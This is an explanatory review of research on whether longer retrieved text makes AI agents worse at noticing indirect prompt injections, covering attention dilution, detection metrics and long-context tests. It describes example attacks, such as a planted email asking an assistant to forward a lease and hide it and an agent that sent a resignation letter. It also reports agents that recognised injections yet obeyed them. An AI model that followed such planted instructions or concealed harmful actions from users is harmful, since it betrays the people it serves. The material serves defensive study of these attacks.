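# How the amount of retrieved text affects an AI agent's ability to notice manipulation

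## What an agent reads, and what counts as noticing manipulation

An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses tools to carry out a task. A user might ask it to summarise an inbox, fix a bug or compare prices, and the model then searches, opens files, reads messages and takes actions until it has finished. Much of the text it reads comes from strangers, some of whom plant instructions in the text in the hope that the agent will follow them. Security researchers call these planted instructions indirect prompt injections, or injections for short. Because agents now read long documents and long histories of their own work, researchers have begun to ask whether an injection becomes harder to notice as more harmless text surrounds it.

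### The agent loop

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 78 papers, divides an agent's work into six steps. The agent receives a system prompt from its developer and a request from its user. It may fetch background documents from a database. The model may then reason in writing about what to do. Next it produces a tool call, which names a tool and supplies details such as which folder to open. The software around the model runs the tool. The result, called the tool output, goes back to the model, and the cycle starts again.

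A model's context is everything it receives as input at one step. Models read it in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. The context grows with every turn of the loop unless the software trims old material.

The developer and the user are trusted sources, but the sender of an incoming email is not, and the model receives that email in the same sequence of tokens as the user's request. Developers place separators between the parts, but according to Wang and colleagues, the model still processes the whole as one sequence, so untrusted text can imitate trusted text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with databases. A programmer can pass a command and a customer's data to a database separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. A language model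 only predicts the next token from the text so far. Training can make it favour the user's instructions, but David C doubts that anyone will completely eliminate this weakness.

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise a sixty-message thread about an office move. Message 41 comes from an outside address and contains a line telling AI assistants to forward the signed lease to that address and leave this out of the summary. That line is the injection, and the rest of the thread is its host text. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar attack that the company demonstrated on its own browser agent. The user wanted an out-of-office reply, but a planted email told the agent to send a resignation letter to the chief executive, and the agent sent it. Injections have also appeared on live websites. Mascellino's *Indirect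 Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found a fake documentation page telling coding agents to buy a $3 licence key. Four of the 26 models Zscaler tested against the scam made the payment.

### Four outcomes

After reading message 41, the email assistant can forward the lease without comment, write the summary without mentioning the line, write the summary and warn the user, or say that the line looks suspicious and forward the lease anyway. Of two common measures, the attack success rate (the share of trials in which the model does what the injection asks) counts the first and last outcomes, and the alert rate (the share in which it flags the injection) counts the last two.

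| What the model does | Attack success? | Alert? |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys without comment | Yes | No |
| Ignores the injection silently | No | No |
| Ignores it and warns the user | No | Yes |
| Notices it and obeys anyway | Yes | Yes |

Silence is the hardest of these to interpret. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent built on a small model opened a calendar that held an injection and replied with the day's appointments. Attacks on this group of office tasks never succeeded, even with no defence in place. According to the paper, the user had asked for information and the model kept answering the question, which has little to do with vigilance. When the task was to post messages, the injected action could accompany a legitimate one, and attacks on the undefended agent succeeded 58% of the time.

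An attack can also fail because the model never saw it. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited a test suite that had recorded a 62.8% attack success rate against the small model Llama 3.1 8B. The software had failed to deliver 39 of the 43 injections, and its scoring counted any use of the attacker's target tool as a success, even when the user's task required that tool. In Shaw's corrected version, the model reached 41 of the 43 injections and followed none, but this result doesn't show whether it recognised any of them. Delivery needs particular care with long inputs because software may cut a document short before the model reads it.

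Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, measured attack success and alerts separately, and found that attacks can succeed less often even when the agent raises fewer alerts. They ran coding agents on software projects in which they had planted code that sends a file to an attacker. (Noticing planted code is much the same problem as noticing an instruction in plain words.) In the main experiment, when the task was to set up the project, attacks succeeded in 24.9% of runs and the agent raised an alert in 34.9%. When the task was to fix a bug, attacks succeeded in 8.6% of runs and the agent raised an alert in 1.3%. Attacks probably succeeded less often during bug fixing because the agent ran the poisoned files less often, which is also the reason Zhu and colleagues give, rather than because it was more careful.

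A model can also notice manipulation and still obey it. James Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave two assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz with five printed problems and an optional challenge, and asked for a complete worked answer sheet. In one version of the PDF, he hid a sixth problem in the machine-readable text that was not visible on the page. Both assistants remarked that this problem was missing from the printed page, and both solved it. Codex also said that it treated embedded notes to AI systems as content, not as instructions. Neither assistant added a sixth answer when given the version without the hidden problem.

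Howard ran each version once per assistant, and solving an extra equation for someone who wants a complete answer sheet is a mild form of compliance. Both assistants also did not follow other hidden requests, including one for a cryptographic signature. Still, the quiz shows that an assistant can remark on odd text and comply with it in the same answer.

Agents can also recognise an attack without stopping it when the stakes are higher. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) studies planted files that use the name of a program library, so that the computer loads them by mistake. The agent explicitly recognised the trick in 29 trials. In 16 of these it took an effective precaution and the planted code never ran, but the code did run in 10 of the other 13. Zhu and colleagues found a similar gap when they added security rules to the agent's instructions.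 The alert rate was 14.8%, compared with 10.5% for an agent with no added instructions, but attack success stayed at about 22%. Often the warning came too late to stop the code. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) suggests one reason why recognition may not be enough to prevent an attack. In agents that reason in writing, the decision to follow an injection forms during the reasoning, some time after the model has read the injected text.

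Attack success rate therefore measures obedience directly and noticing only indirectly. Definitions of obedience also vary. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition with about 272,000 attack attempts. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent both took the harmful action and concealed it from the user. Under these rules, an agent that forwarded the lease and then told the user would count as having resisted the attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, roughly twice its published success rate.

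Alerts are also an imperfect measure, because a model may mention its suspicion only in its reasoning, where the user may never look. In one *INFUSE* (2026) example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 named an injection in its reasoning and then continued its original task. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) warns that counting cautious phrases can include safety talk written for show and will miss any detection the model doesn't put into words. *Not an A11y* (2026), a study of phone agents, uses "clean rejection" for both agents that ignore the injection and agents that explicitly reject it.

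### Five meanings of "long context"

The phrase "long context" can refer to five different things, and in real work they tend to increase together.

Retrieved text varies most obviously in amount, such as sixty messages instead of six. Its coherence can vary separately. A line about the lease looks natural among sixty messages about one office move, but stands out among unrelated encyclopaedia articles that an experimenter has added as padding. The injection's position can also vary, and it may be in message 2, message 41 or message 60. Dziemian and colleagues always placed theirs in the last segment of the agent's transcript, so their figures apply to text that the model has only just read.

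An agent may also take many steps before it reaches the injection, so an agent that takes fewer steps may never reach it. Zhu and colleagues describe a pair of runs in which an ordinary request led to 52 tool calls and the agent reached the planted code. A terse request for the same work led to 37 calls, and the agent avoided the code only because it stopped before reaching it.

Finally, the text may contain other instructions that compete with the injection. A thread full of legitimate requests (confirm the parking spaces, send Priya the floor plan) gives the model more to sort through than an equally long thread that only reports news. An experimenter who compares a short task with a long one changes several of these factors at once and cannot tell which made the difference.

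### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, is one way to score noticing. An observer judges some texts that contain an injection and some that do not. Flagging an injection is a hit, and passing one is a miss. Flagging a clean text is a false alarm, and passing one is a correct rejection. Engineers who test detectors, the separate programs or models that label texts as injected or clean, usually report misses as a false negative rate, the share of injected texts that the detector passes, and false alarms as a false positive rate, the share of clean texts that it flags.

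The theory assumes that the observer weighs the evidence in each text and raises a flag when the evidence exceeds a threshold. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets out, two numbers then describe its behaviour. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the typical evidence from signal and from noise, measured in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. With H for the hit rate and F for the false alarm rate:

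d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A higher c means the observer needs more evidence before it flags anything.

Suppose a detector catches 80% of injections in short emails and flags 10% of clean ones. Its d′ is z(0.80) − z(0.10) = 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12. The table compares this result with two invented ones for long threads.

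| | Hits | Misses | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short emails | 80% | 20% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Long threads, case A | 60% | 40% | 3% | 2.13 | 0.81 |
| Long threads, case B | 60% | 40% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |

Misses double in both cases. In case A, though, the detector separates injected from clean text as well as before, with d′ still at about 2.1. It has become more reluctant to raise a flag, much as human screeners do when targets are rare. An operator could lower the threshold and recover the lost hits, at the price of the old false alarms. In case B the detector has lost some of its ability to tell the two kinds of text apart, and no change of threshold will restore it. A report that gives only the false negative rate cannot distinguish A from B. (The formulas assume that evidence from clean and injected texts is equally spread out; if long inputs change that,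 one pair of rates can mislead.)

System prompts can shift a language model's criterion. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) varied the system prompt for 13 models and recorded which safe and unsafe requests each model refused. The average c was 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusal and 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering, and the shift went the same way in all 13 models. Changes in d′ were smaller and less consistent. The experiment shows that the text around a request can change how readily a model refuses without much changing how well it tells safe requests from unsafe ones. It is only an analogy for injections, because the requests came from users rather than from planted text.

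Attack success rate is also a weak measure because it doesn't count false alarms. An agent that ignored everything in its tool outputs would score a perfect 0%, but it would be useless for any task in which the user wants it to act on what it reads. Wang and colleagues found a similar problem in some defences, which look strong on existing tests because they suppress the material the agent reads, but do badly on tasks where the agent has to rely on that material.

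### The question in testable form

To show that an attack succeeds because the input is long, an experimenter needs to test the same attack in a short text as well. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple attacks often get past defences when the input runs from thousands to tens of thousands of tokens, but that result alone does not show that length is the cause.

*MINE* (2026) uses a design of this kind. It starts with a set of short passages with injections, each paired with a question. The experimenters expanded the text before and after the sentence that contains the answer, producing 694 long versions that averaged 4,032 words. They then ran every defence on both the short and the long version of each sample.

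The equivalent test for agents keeps the model, the user's task and the wording of the injection fixed, and changes only the host text. It varies the text's length separately from its coherence, the injection's position, the number of earlier steps and the number of competing instructions. The experimenter confirms that the injection reached the model, records which of the four outcomes followed, and runs each text again without the injection to count false alarms. If longer host text makes agents worse at noticing, d′ should fall as the text grows.

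## Theory: why more text could hide an instruction, or weaken it

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which interpret each token by mixing in information from the tokens before it. The weights in each mix add up to a fixed total, so adding text can leave less weight for what was already there. This is a reason to expect a long inbox to hide an injection. But the reduced weight can also weaken the injection's influence on the model, and theory alone isn't enough to determine which effect is larger.

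### How attention works

A transformer stores each token as a list of numbers, which it updates in a series of layers. The layers contain attention heads, which move information between tokens. Suppose the email assistant has read the sixty-message thread and is about to write the first word of its summary. Each head computes a list called a query from the last token and a list called a key from every token so far. It multiplies the query with each key to get a score. Training adjusts these calculations so that the tokens most useful to a head tend to get high scores.

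A function called the softmax converts the scores into weights. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. For three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights always sum to one, and none can be exactly zero. The head then computes a third list, called the value, from each token, multiplies each value by its token's weight, and adds up the results.

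### The dilution formula

Suppose that one token matters, such as a word in message 41 that shows the line is addressed to an AI. Its score is higher by Δ than the scores of n competing tokens, which all score the same. Its weight is then

w = e^Δ / (e^Δ + n)

With Δ = 8, e^Δ is about 2,981, and the weight falls quickly as the thread grows:

| Competing tokens (n) | Weight when Δ = 8 | Δ needed to keep half the weight |
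|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 9.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 11.5 |

The last column comes from setting w to one half, which requires e^Δ = n, or Δ = ln n. Making the text ten times longer raises the advantage needed by about 2.3.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues prove a general version of this result in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024). If a head's highest and lowest scores over n tokens differ by δ, no token's weight can exceed e^δ / n. They also prove that δ has an upper limit in any transformer with a finite vocabulary and the usual continuous components. With enough text, every head that attends to the whole input must therefore give each token only a small weight.

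The amount of text needed to dilute attention varies greatly between heads. When Veličković and colleagues gave Google's small model Gemma 2B a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the spread δ averaged 5.7 across its heads, with a maximum of 14.8. A head with the average spread could put no more than 7% of its weight on one token in that file. By the same formula, the head with the widest spread could keep half its weight on one token among 2.6 million others.

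The fall in weight can also make a model's answers much less accurate. Veličković and colleagues trained a model with a single head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its accuracy was 98.6% on sets of 16, 53.8% on sets of 1,024 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384.

In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to find the relevant document among many in its context, then measured dilution as the collection grew. With 500 documents, the relevant one supplied 0.91 of the output of a key attention layer. With 10,000 documents, about a million tokens, its share was 0.01, although the layer's total output had shrunk by only about a third. The model's accuracy on web search questions fell from 95.8% to 0.2%. The model had seen only 256 documents at a time in training, so the unfamiliar length may explain part of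 the drop. The accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which had no special training for the task, fell from 95.0% to 16.2%.

*LongGuard* (2026) comes closer to the problem of manipulation because it studies guardrails, which are models that check text for unsafe content. As harmless filler lengthened the input from 250 to 32,000 tokens, attention to the unsafe passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 in the six guardrails examined. When the experimenters lengthened the input by repeating the unsafe passage instead, attention to it was higher at 32,000 tokens than at 250. This is good evidence that the harmless text, rather than length itself, caused the drop.

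### What the formula leaves out

In real text, competing tokens have different scores. If one competing token also has an advantage of 8, the weight in the 1,000-token example falls from 0.75 to 0.43, the same effect as adding nearly 3,000 ordinary tokens. A thread full of genuine requests may therefore dilute an injected request more than a much longer thread of news. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) bases its theory of long-context failure on the strongest distractor. In *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, Hayase and Karakida (2026) prove that how much a head's scores must sharpen as text grows depends on how many competing tokens score close to the top, which explains why earlier theories disagreed about the rate.

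Developers can also counteract dilution by multiplying every score by s ln n, where s is a constant. The weight then becomes 1 / (1 + n^(1 − sΔ)), which no longer shrinks as n grows if sΔ is greater than 1. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) lists several methods that adjust scores for long inputs, including one associated with the Qwen models. In the retrieval experiment by Gollapudi and colleagues, this kind of scaling raised accuracy with 10,000 documents from 0.2% to about 17%. The relevant document still received only 1.9% of the attention in the key layer, up from 0.18%.

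A model also has many attention heads, and one may pick up a token that the others miss. With 5,000 documents, at least one head in the key layer ranked the relevant document first for 33% of the questions, but the model answered only 18.8% of them correctly. The formula also treats an injection as one token, but an actual injection is usually a sentence or more. And an agent that reasons in writing can copy a suspicious line into its own notes, which makes it recent text again.

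### Why position matters

Models do not treat all token positions alike, which the formula ignores. In a language model, a token can draw information only from itself and earlier tokens, a restriction known as causal masking. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that the first token can therefore influence every later one, both directly and through the tokens in between. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a simplified transformer made only of attention layers, this advantage grows with each layer until the first token dominates.

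Position encodings, which give a model information about word order, tend to work in the opposite direction. One type subtracts a penalty from each word's score in proportion to how far back the word is. With a penalty of 0.05 per token, a word 160 tokens back loses 8 points, which is the entire advantage in the example above. Rotary encoding, another common type, has a similar but much weaker effect, according to Wu and colleagues.

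Residual connections, which carry each token's existing information through a layer and add the output of attention to it, also favour recent text. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues added them to the theory in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) and compared its predictions with the measured influence of each position in ten models. The average error fell from 0.62 to 0.09 on a scale where 1 is the length of the whole input. In many cases the first and last tokens had the most influence and the middle had the least. This resembles the "lost in the middle" pattern, in which models use information in the middle of a long input less well than information at either end. But most of the measurements used inputs of only 256 tokens, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link to actual retrieval failures for future work.

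Some tokens receive a lot of attention but contribute little information. Researchers call them attention sinks, and the most common one is the marker at the start of the input. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that this marker received almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B in a typical prompt. They argue that a sink lets a head do almost nothing when it has nothing useful to add. For example, one head in Gemma 7B responds strongly after an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start marker. Some newer models have a built-in sink, but *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) notes that the first token can still receive substantial attention in DeepSeek-V4.

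A sink adds a large constant to the denominator of the dilution formula. This gives the token that matters less weight at every length, but the weight also falls more slowly as text is added. That slower decline may be one reason attention to the unsafe passage in *LongGuard* fell only three- to fivefold while the input grew 128-fold.

Long documents are rare in training data, so models get little practice connecting distant tokens. *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* (2024) compared models whose training texts were cut at about 2,000 or 4,000 tokens. Despite their different maximum lengths, the models could use similar lengths of text once they had seen the relevant distances between tokens about equally often. Training can also teach a preference for certain positions. In a small experiment, Wu and colleagues placed the answers in the training data only at the beginning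 or end of each sequence, and models with position encodings became worse at using the middle. This did not happen when the answers were spread evenly.

These effects make message 41 a poor place for an injection and the end of the newest tool output a better one. They also make the effect of padding depend on where an experimenter adds it. Text between the user's request and the injection moves them apart, whereas text after the injection moves both further from the end of the context.

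### The distraction effect

In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 8B a task, such as judging the attitude of a sentence, and recorded how much the last token of the prompt attended to the task instruction. With clean data, certain attention heads attended mainly to that instruction. When the data contained an injected instruction, their attention shifted to it, which the paper calls the distraction effect. The shift was larger for types of attack that succeeded more often, but this correlation across attack types does not prove that the shift caused the model to obey.

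Attention Tracker uses the effect to detect injected instructions. It first compares attention on 30 random sentences, with and without a command to ignore the previous instruction, to find the heads that show the shift most clearly. It then averages these heads' attention to the user's instruction and flags a text when this "focus score" is too low.

The dilution formula shows why such a detector could be less reliable on long inputs. Suppose the user's instruction acts as a single token with an advantage of 8, and so does an injection. In 1,000 tokens of data, the instruction has a weight of 0.75 without the injection and 0.43 with it. In 10,000 tokens, the weights are 0.23 and 0.19. A threshold of 0.5 would separate clean from attacked texts at 1,000 tokens but flag both at 10,000. The gap between them also shrinks from 0.32 to 0.04, so even with a lower threshold, ordinary variation between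 texts could cause errors.

*Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) found this kind of overlap in practice. In Llama 3 8B, clean short texts had visibly higher focus scores than attacked ones, but the scores largely overlapped for the long tool outputs in AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks. Dilution may not fully explain this. In the smaller Qwen2 1.5B, about 42% of attention heads put relatively more attention on the user's instruction when an AgentDojo text contained an injection, the opposite of the distraction effect. The tool outputs also differed from the short texts in structure, and the paper used only 51 AgentDojo samples.

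### Competing predictions

Longer host text could weaken the signs that message 41 is suspicious, the user's request and any warning from the developer, or the injected command itself. These possibilities have different consequences:

| What loses influence | Obedience | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of manipulation | Unchanged or higher | Fewer |
| The user's task and any warnings | Higher | Fewer, if the warnings prompted them |
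| The injected command | Lower | Probably fewer |

If the signs of manipulation fade, the agent or detector becomes worse at telling injected text from clean text, and d′ falls. The agent obeys more often only if recognising the attack was what had stopped it before. If a warning fades, the agent may instead become less ready to flag anything, which would appear as a higher criterion with d′ unchanged. If the command fades, the agent is less likely to forward the lease, but it also has less reason to mention the line, so in many runs it would do neither.

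Adding text may also weaken the user's request and the injection together. In a single head, adding harmless tokens shrinks both weights but does not change the ratio between them. If the user's request has an advantage of 9 and the injection has one of 8, the request has 2.7 times the injection's weight in both 1,000 and 100,000 tokens of host text. A model that follows whichever instruction has more weight would be equally easy to hijack at both lengths. A model that acts on an instruction only when its weight passes some minimum would obey the injection less often in the longer text, but it would also do worse at the user's task.

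A detector's misses can therefore rise with length while attack success rises, falls or stays the same. This depends on recognition and obedience being partly separate inside a model. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) provide some evidence of this separation. They ran 2,000 attacks on each of two open models, sorted the attacks by whether the model had obeyed, and compared several methods of reading the model's internal state. The scores below give the chance that a method ranks a random attack above a random clean text, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

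| Method and model | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker, Qwen3.6 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Attention Tracker, Gemma 4 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| PIShield, Qwen3.6 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| PIShield, Gemma 4 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

PIShield is a classifier trained to detect injections. Gupta and Tembey suggest that it responds most strongly to blatant attacks, which the model also rejects easily, while Attention Tracker measures how much the injected text influences the answer. They caution that differences in wording, length or attack type could explain part of the pattern.

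Gupta and Tembey did not vary text length systematically, so their results do not show which signal would weaken first. If padding mainly weakens the signal that PIShield uses, alerts should become rarer while attacks succeed about as often as before. If it mainly weakens the pull on attention that Attention Tracker measures, attacks should fail more often, even if the agent is no better at recognising them.

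## Long-context tests without an attacker

Much of the worry about long inputs comes from experiments that don't involve manipulation. An experimenter hides a fact in a long text, asks a model about it and counts the correct answers. Models usually do worse as the text gets longer, but how much worse depends on the model, the question and the kind of text. The question also specifies what to look for, whereas an assistant summarising an email thread has no particular reason to search for an injection.

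### Early experiments on position and length

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave language models 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google. Each question came with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages. Only one contained the answer, and a search system had picked the others because they looked relevant. The experimenters varied where the passage with the answer appeared in the list.

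Models were usually most accurate when the passage containing the answer came first or last, and least accurate when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when it received only that passage, and 56.1% when it received no passages and relied on what it had learned in training. With 20 or 30 passages and the answer in the middle, its accuracy could fall below its score with no passages. A version of the same model that accepted longer inputs did no better on inputs short enough for both.

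In a second test, models had to look up a random code in a list of up to 300 pairs of codes. Claude 1.3 did this almost perfectly, but several other models struggled with pairs in the middle of the list. Lookup became nearly perfect when the experimenters gave the code before the list as well as after it. Because of causal masking, a model can recognise the match while reading the list only if the code came first. The same change made little difference to the Wikipedia questions.

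Thirty passages of at most 100 tokens come to about 3,000 tokens, which is short by current standards. Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024), in *Same Task, More Tokens*, tested similar lengths but kept each problem fixed while varying the amount of text around it. Every problem required two facts. For example, a model might read that Julie Baker is younger than Julian Barton and, elsewhere in the text, that Samantha Arnold is younger than Julie Baker. It then had to say whether Samantha Arnold is younger than Julian Barton. Across five models, including GPT-4, average accuracy fell from 0.92 on the problems without added text to 0.68 at 3,000 tokens.

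On longer inputs, the models more often ignored instructions about the form of the answer, for example by giving the conclusion first when told to reason first. They also leaned towards answering "false", although half of the statements were true. This looks like a higher criterion for answering "true". If agents treat injections in the same way, they will raise fewer alerts in long texts even if their sensitivity does not fall.

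### Length alone

Adding text makes the input longer, but it usually also adds irrelevant material and moves the important fact further from the question. Levy and colleagues avoided irrelevant material by padding the input with copies of the two key paragraphs. Accuracy still fell as the input grew, although GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lost less accuracy than they did with irrelevant padding.

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) used maths, general knowledge and programming problems that models can solve in short form, and put up to 30,000 tokens of essays between the information and the question. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the problem word for word. At the greatest length, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 general knowledge problems exactly, about as many as without the essays, but its accuracy in solving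 them dropped by 24.2%.

They then replaced the essays with blank spaces. In one example, x1 is 100, x2 equals x1 and x3 is x2 plus 46. After 25,000 spaces, the model correctly worked out that x2 is 100, then wrote that it did not have the value of x2 and could not find x3.

In the strictest version, the model could not attend to the filler, so it could read only the text from the short version, but the information and the question were up to 30,000 positions apart. Llama's accuracy fell from 86.1% to 66.5% on school maths problems, and from 97% to 47% on a task that only required adding three numbers from a list. Dilution cannot explain these losses, because tokens that a model cannot attend to receive no attention weight. Du and colleagues connect the losses with earlier work on how training accustoms models to some positions more than others.

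GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 did much better. GPT-4o added the three numbers without error at every length, and 30,000 blank spaces reduced its accuracy on general knowledge questions by only one percentage point. It lost seven points on the school maths problems, while Gemini 2.0 improved on them. Anthropic's Claude, however, started at 82.2% on the general knowledge questions and lost 67.6 points with 30,000 blank spaces, a larger drop than blank or hidden filler caused in either small model. Length alone can therefore greatly reduce accuracy, but the size of the drop varies widely between models and tasks.

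### Distractors and word overlap

Text that resembles the answer lowers a model's accuracy more than unrelated text does. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested this in 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chroma sells software that retrieves selected passages for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long inputs are unreliable. But it published its code, and its main findings agree with academic work.

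In one test, Chroma asked models for the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate. The answer, to write every week, was hidden among essays or scientific papers. Chroma then added similar sentences as distractors, such as one about the best writing tip from a college professor. One distractor lowered accuracy and four lowered it further, with a larger effect in longer texts. When they failed, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 tended to respond that they could find no answer, while the GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one.

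*UNREAL* (2026) compared distractors chosen by a search system with the same number of random ones, and always included the passage containing the answer. The chosen distractors did more harm, and the difference grew with the amount of text. This fits attention theory's prediction that a few strong competitors can matter more than thousands of ordinary tokens.

Tests can also make retrieval look easier than it is by repeating words from the hidden fact in the question. *NoLiMa* (2025), a test by researchers at LMU Munich and Adobe, removes most of this overlap. In one example, the hidden fact is that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, and the question is which character has been to Helsinki. Answering requires knowing that the museum is in Helsinki.

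In *NoLiMa*, 11 models scored less than half as high at 32,000 tokens as they had on short texts. GPT-4o, one of the best, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. Three models trained to reason in writing, o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, all scored below 50% on longer texts, according to The Decoder's *AI language models struggle to connect the dots in long texts*. Most of the questions depend on outside knowledge as well as on wording, so *NoLiMa* does not isolate the effect of word overlap. Chroma varied how closely a hidden sentence resembled the question and found that accuracy fell faster with length when the two were less alike.

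### Whether odd text stands out

An injection might be easier to spot when the text around it is about an unrelated subject. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), a test based on whole novels, criticises ordinary retrieval tests because the hidden sentence is unrelated to the text around it and so easier to find.

Experimental results are mixed on whether text is easier to find when its topic differs from that of the surrounding text. Chroma hid sentences about computer science in a collection of essays, and models found them much more easily than sentences on the essays' own themes. In a collection of scientific papers, however, off-topic sentences had almost no advantage. Levy and colleagues found that adding passages from books hurt most models' performance more than adding paragraphs from similar problems, although they had expected the key facts to be easier to find among the book passages.

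A possible explanation is that the book passages were continuous prose, while the similar paragraphs were unconnected. Chroma found that all 18 models did better when it shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text, even though a stray sentence should stand out more in a coherent essay. Coherent text may take up more of a model's attention, but neither experiment examined the models' internals to check. Injection experiments that use scrambled or unrelated text as padding may therefore be easier for a model than those that use a real document of the same length.

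### How the position effect has changed

The dip in the middle has become less consistent since 2023. *HELMET* (2024) repeated the position tests with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally did best with facts near the end of the input. In long inputs, they often did better with facts in the middle than with facts at the start. Chroma placed its hidden sentences at 11 positions and saw no notable difference in results between positions.

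Training is probably part of the reason models miss information in the middle of long texts. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) describes a model trained on questions about short segments placed anywhere in texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. This training greatly reduced the problem without changing the model's design.

Position still matters in some tasks. When Chroma asked models to copy long strings of repeated words containing one odd word, the models placed the odd word correctly most often when it came near the beginning. "Lost in the middle" is therefore a poor general rule for current models, and experimenters have to measure the effect of position for each model and task.

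### Where things stand in late 2026

The best models now accept about a million tokens and do well on tests that would have been impossible in 2023. In one of these, GraphWalks, a model reads a long list of links between randomly named points. It then has to list either the points it can reach from a starting point by following the links or the points that link directly to a given one (its "parents"). The table shows results for two Anthropic models, which Agentpedia reports from the company's June 2026 system card, and for two small open models, from *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026).

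| Model | Test | Shorter input | Longer input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | GraphWalks, following links | 91.1 at 256,000 tokens | 79.4 at 1 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | GraphWalks, following links | 85.9 at 256,000 tokens | 68.1 at 1 million |
| Qwen2.5-7B | *NoLiMa* | 36.7 at 4,000 tokens | 17.2 at 32,000 |
| Qwen3-4B | *NoLiMa* | 30.6 at 4,000 tokens | 4.0 at 32,000 |
| Qwen3-4B | RULER questions on documents | 85.2 at 4,000 tokens | 75.4 at 32,000 |

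GraphWalks scores combine how many of the correct points a model lists with how many of its listed points are correct, so they are not comparable with the other rows. Longer GraphWalks inputs also contain larger networks, which makes the problem itself harder. On the parents version, Mythos 5 still scored 97.5 at a million tokens and Opus 4.8 scored 83.3. Even the strongest models can lose accuracy on very long inputs, but at lengths hundreds of times greater than those at which GPT-4 lost accuracy in 2024.

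In the last two rows, the same small model lost about a tenth of its score on one test and nearly nine tenths on the other, so the result depends heavily on the test. RULER's questions are not trivial, because its documents are only potentially relevant to them, but answering them doesn't require the indirect associations that *NoLiMa* requires.

Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5, which is in the same class as Mythos 5, as staying focused across millions of tokens in long tasks. That is the developer's own description, and focus on a task is different from alertness to things outside it. The newer flagships, including Claude Fable 5.2, are stronger overall, but general rankings are less informative about long inputs than they used to be. The testing company Artificial Analysis included its long-context reasoning test, AA-LCR, among the nine tests behind the index in *GPT-6 Astra (max)* (2026).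 By November, when it published *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* (2026), it had replaced that set with one that omits AA-LCR. Both models accept a million tokens, but that limit doesn't measure how well they use the input.

Extra text can also reduce how much a model reasons. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) gave models difficult maths problems either alone or with other material in the context. The added material reduced performance by 9% for gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking, 12% for Qwen3.5-27B and 15% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview. All the models wrote less reasoning for the same problems, in some cases 74% less on average.

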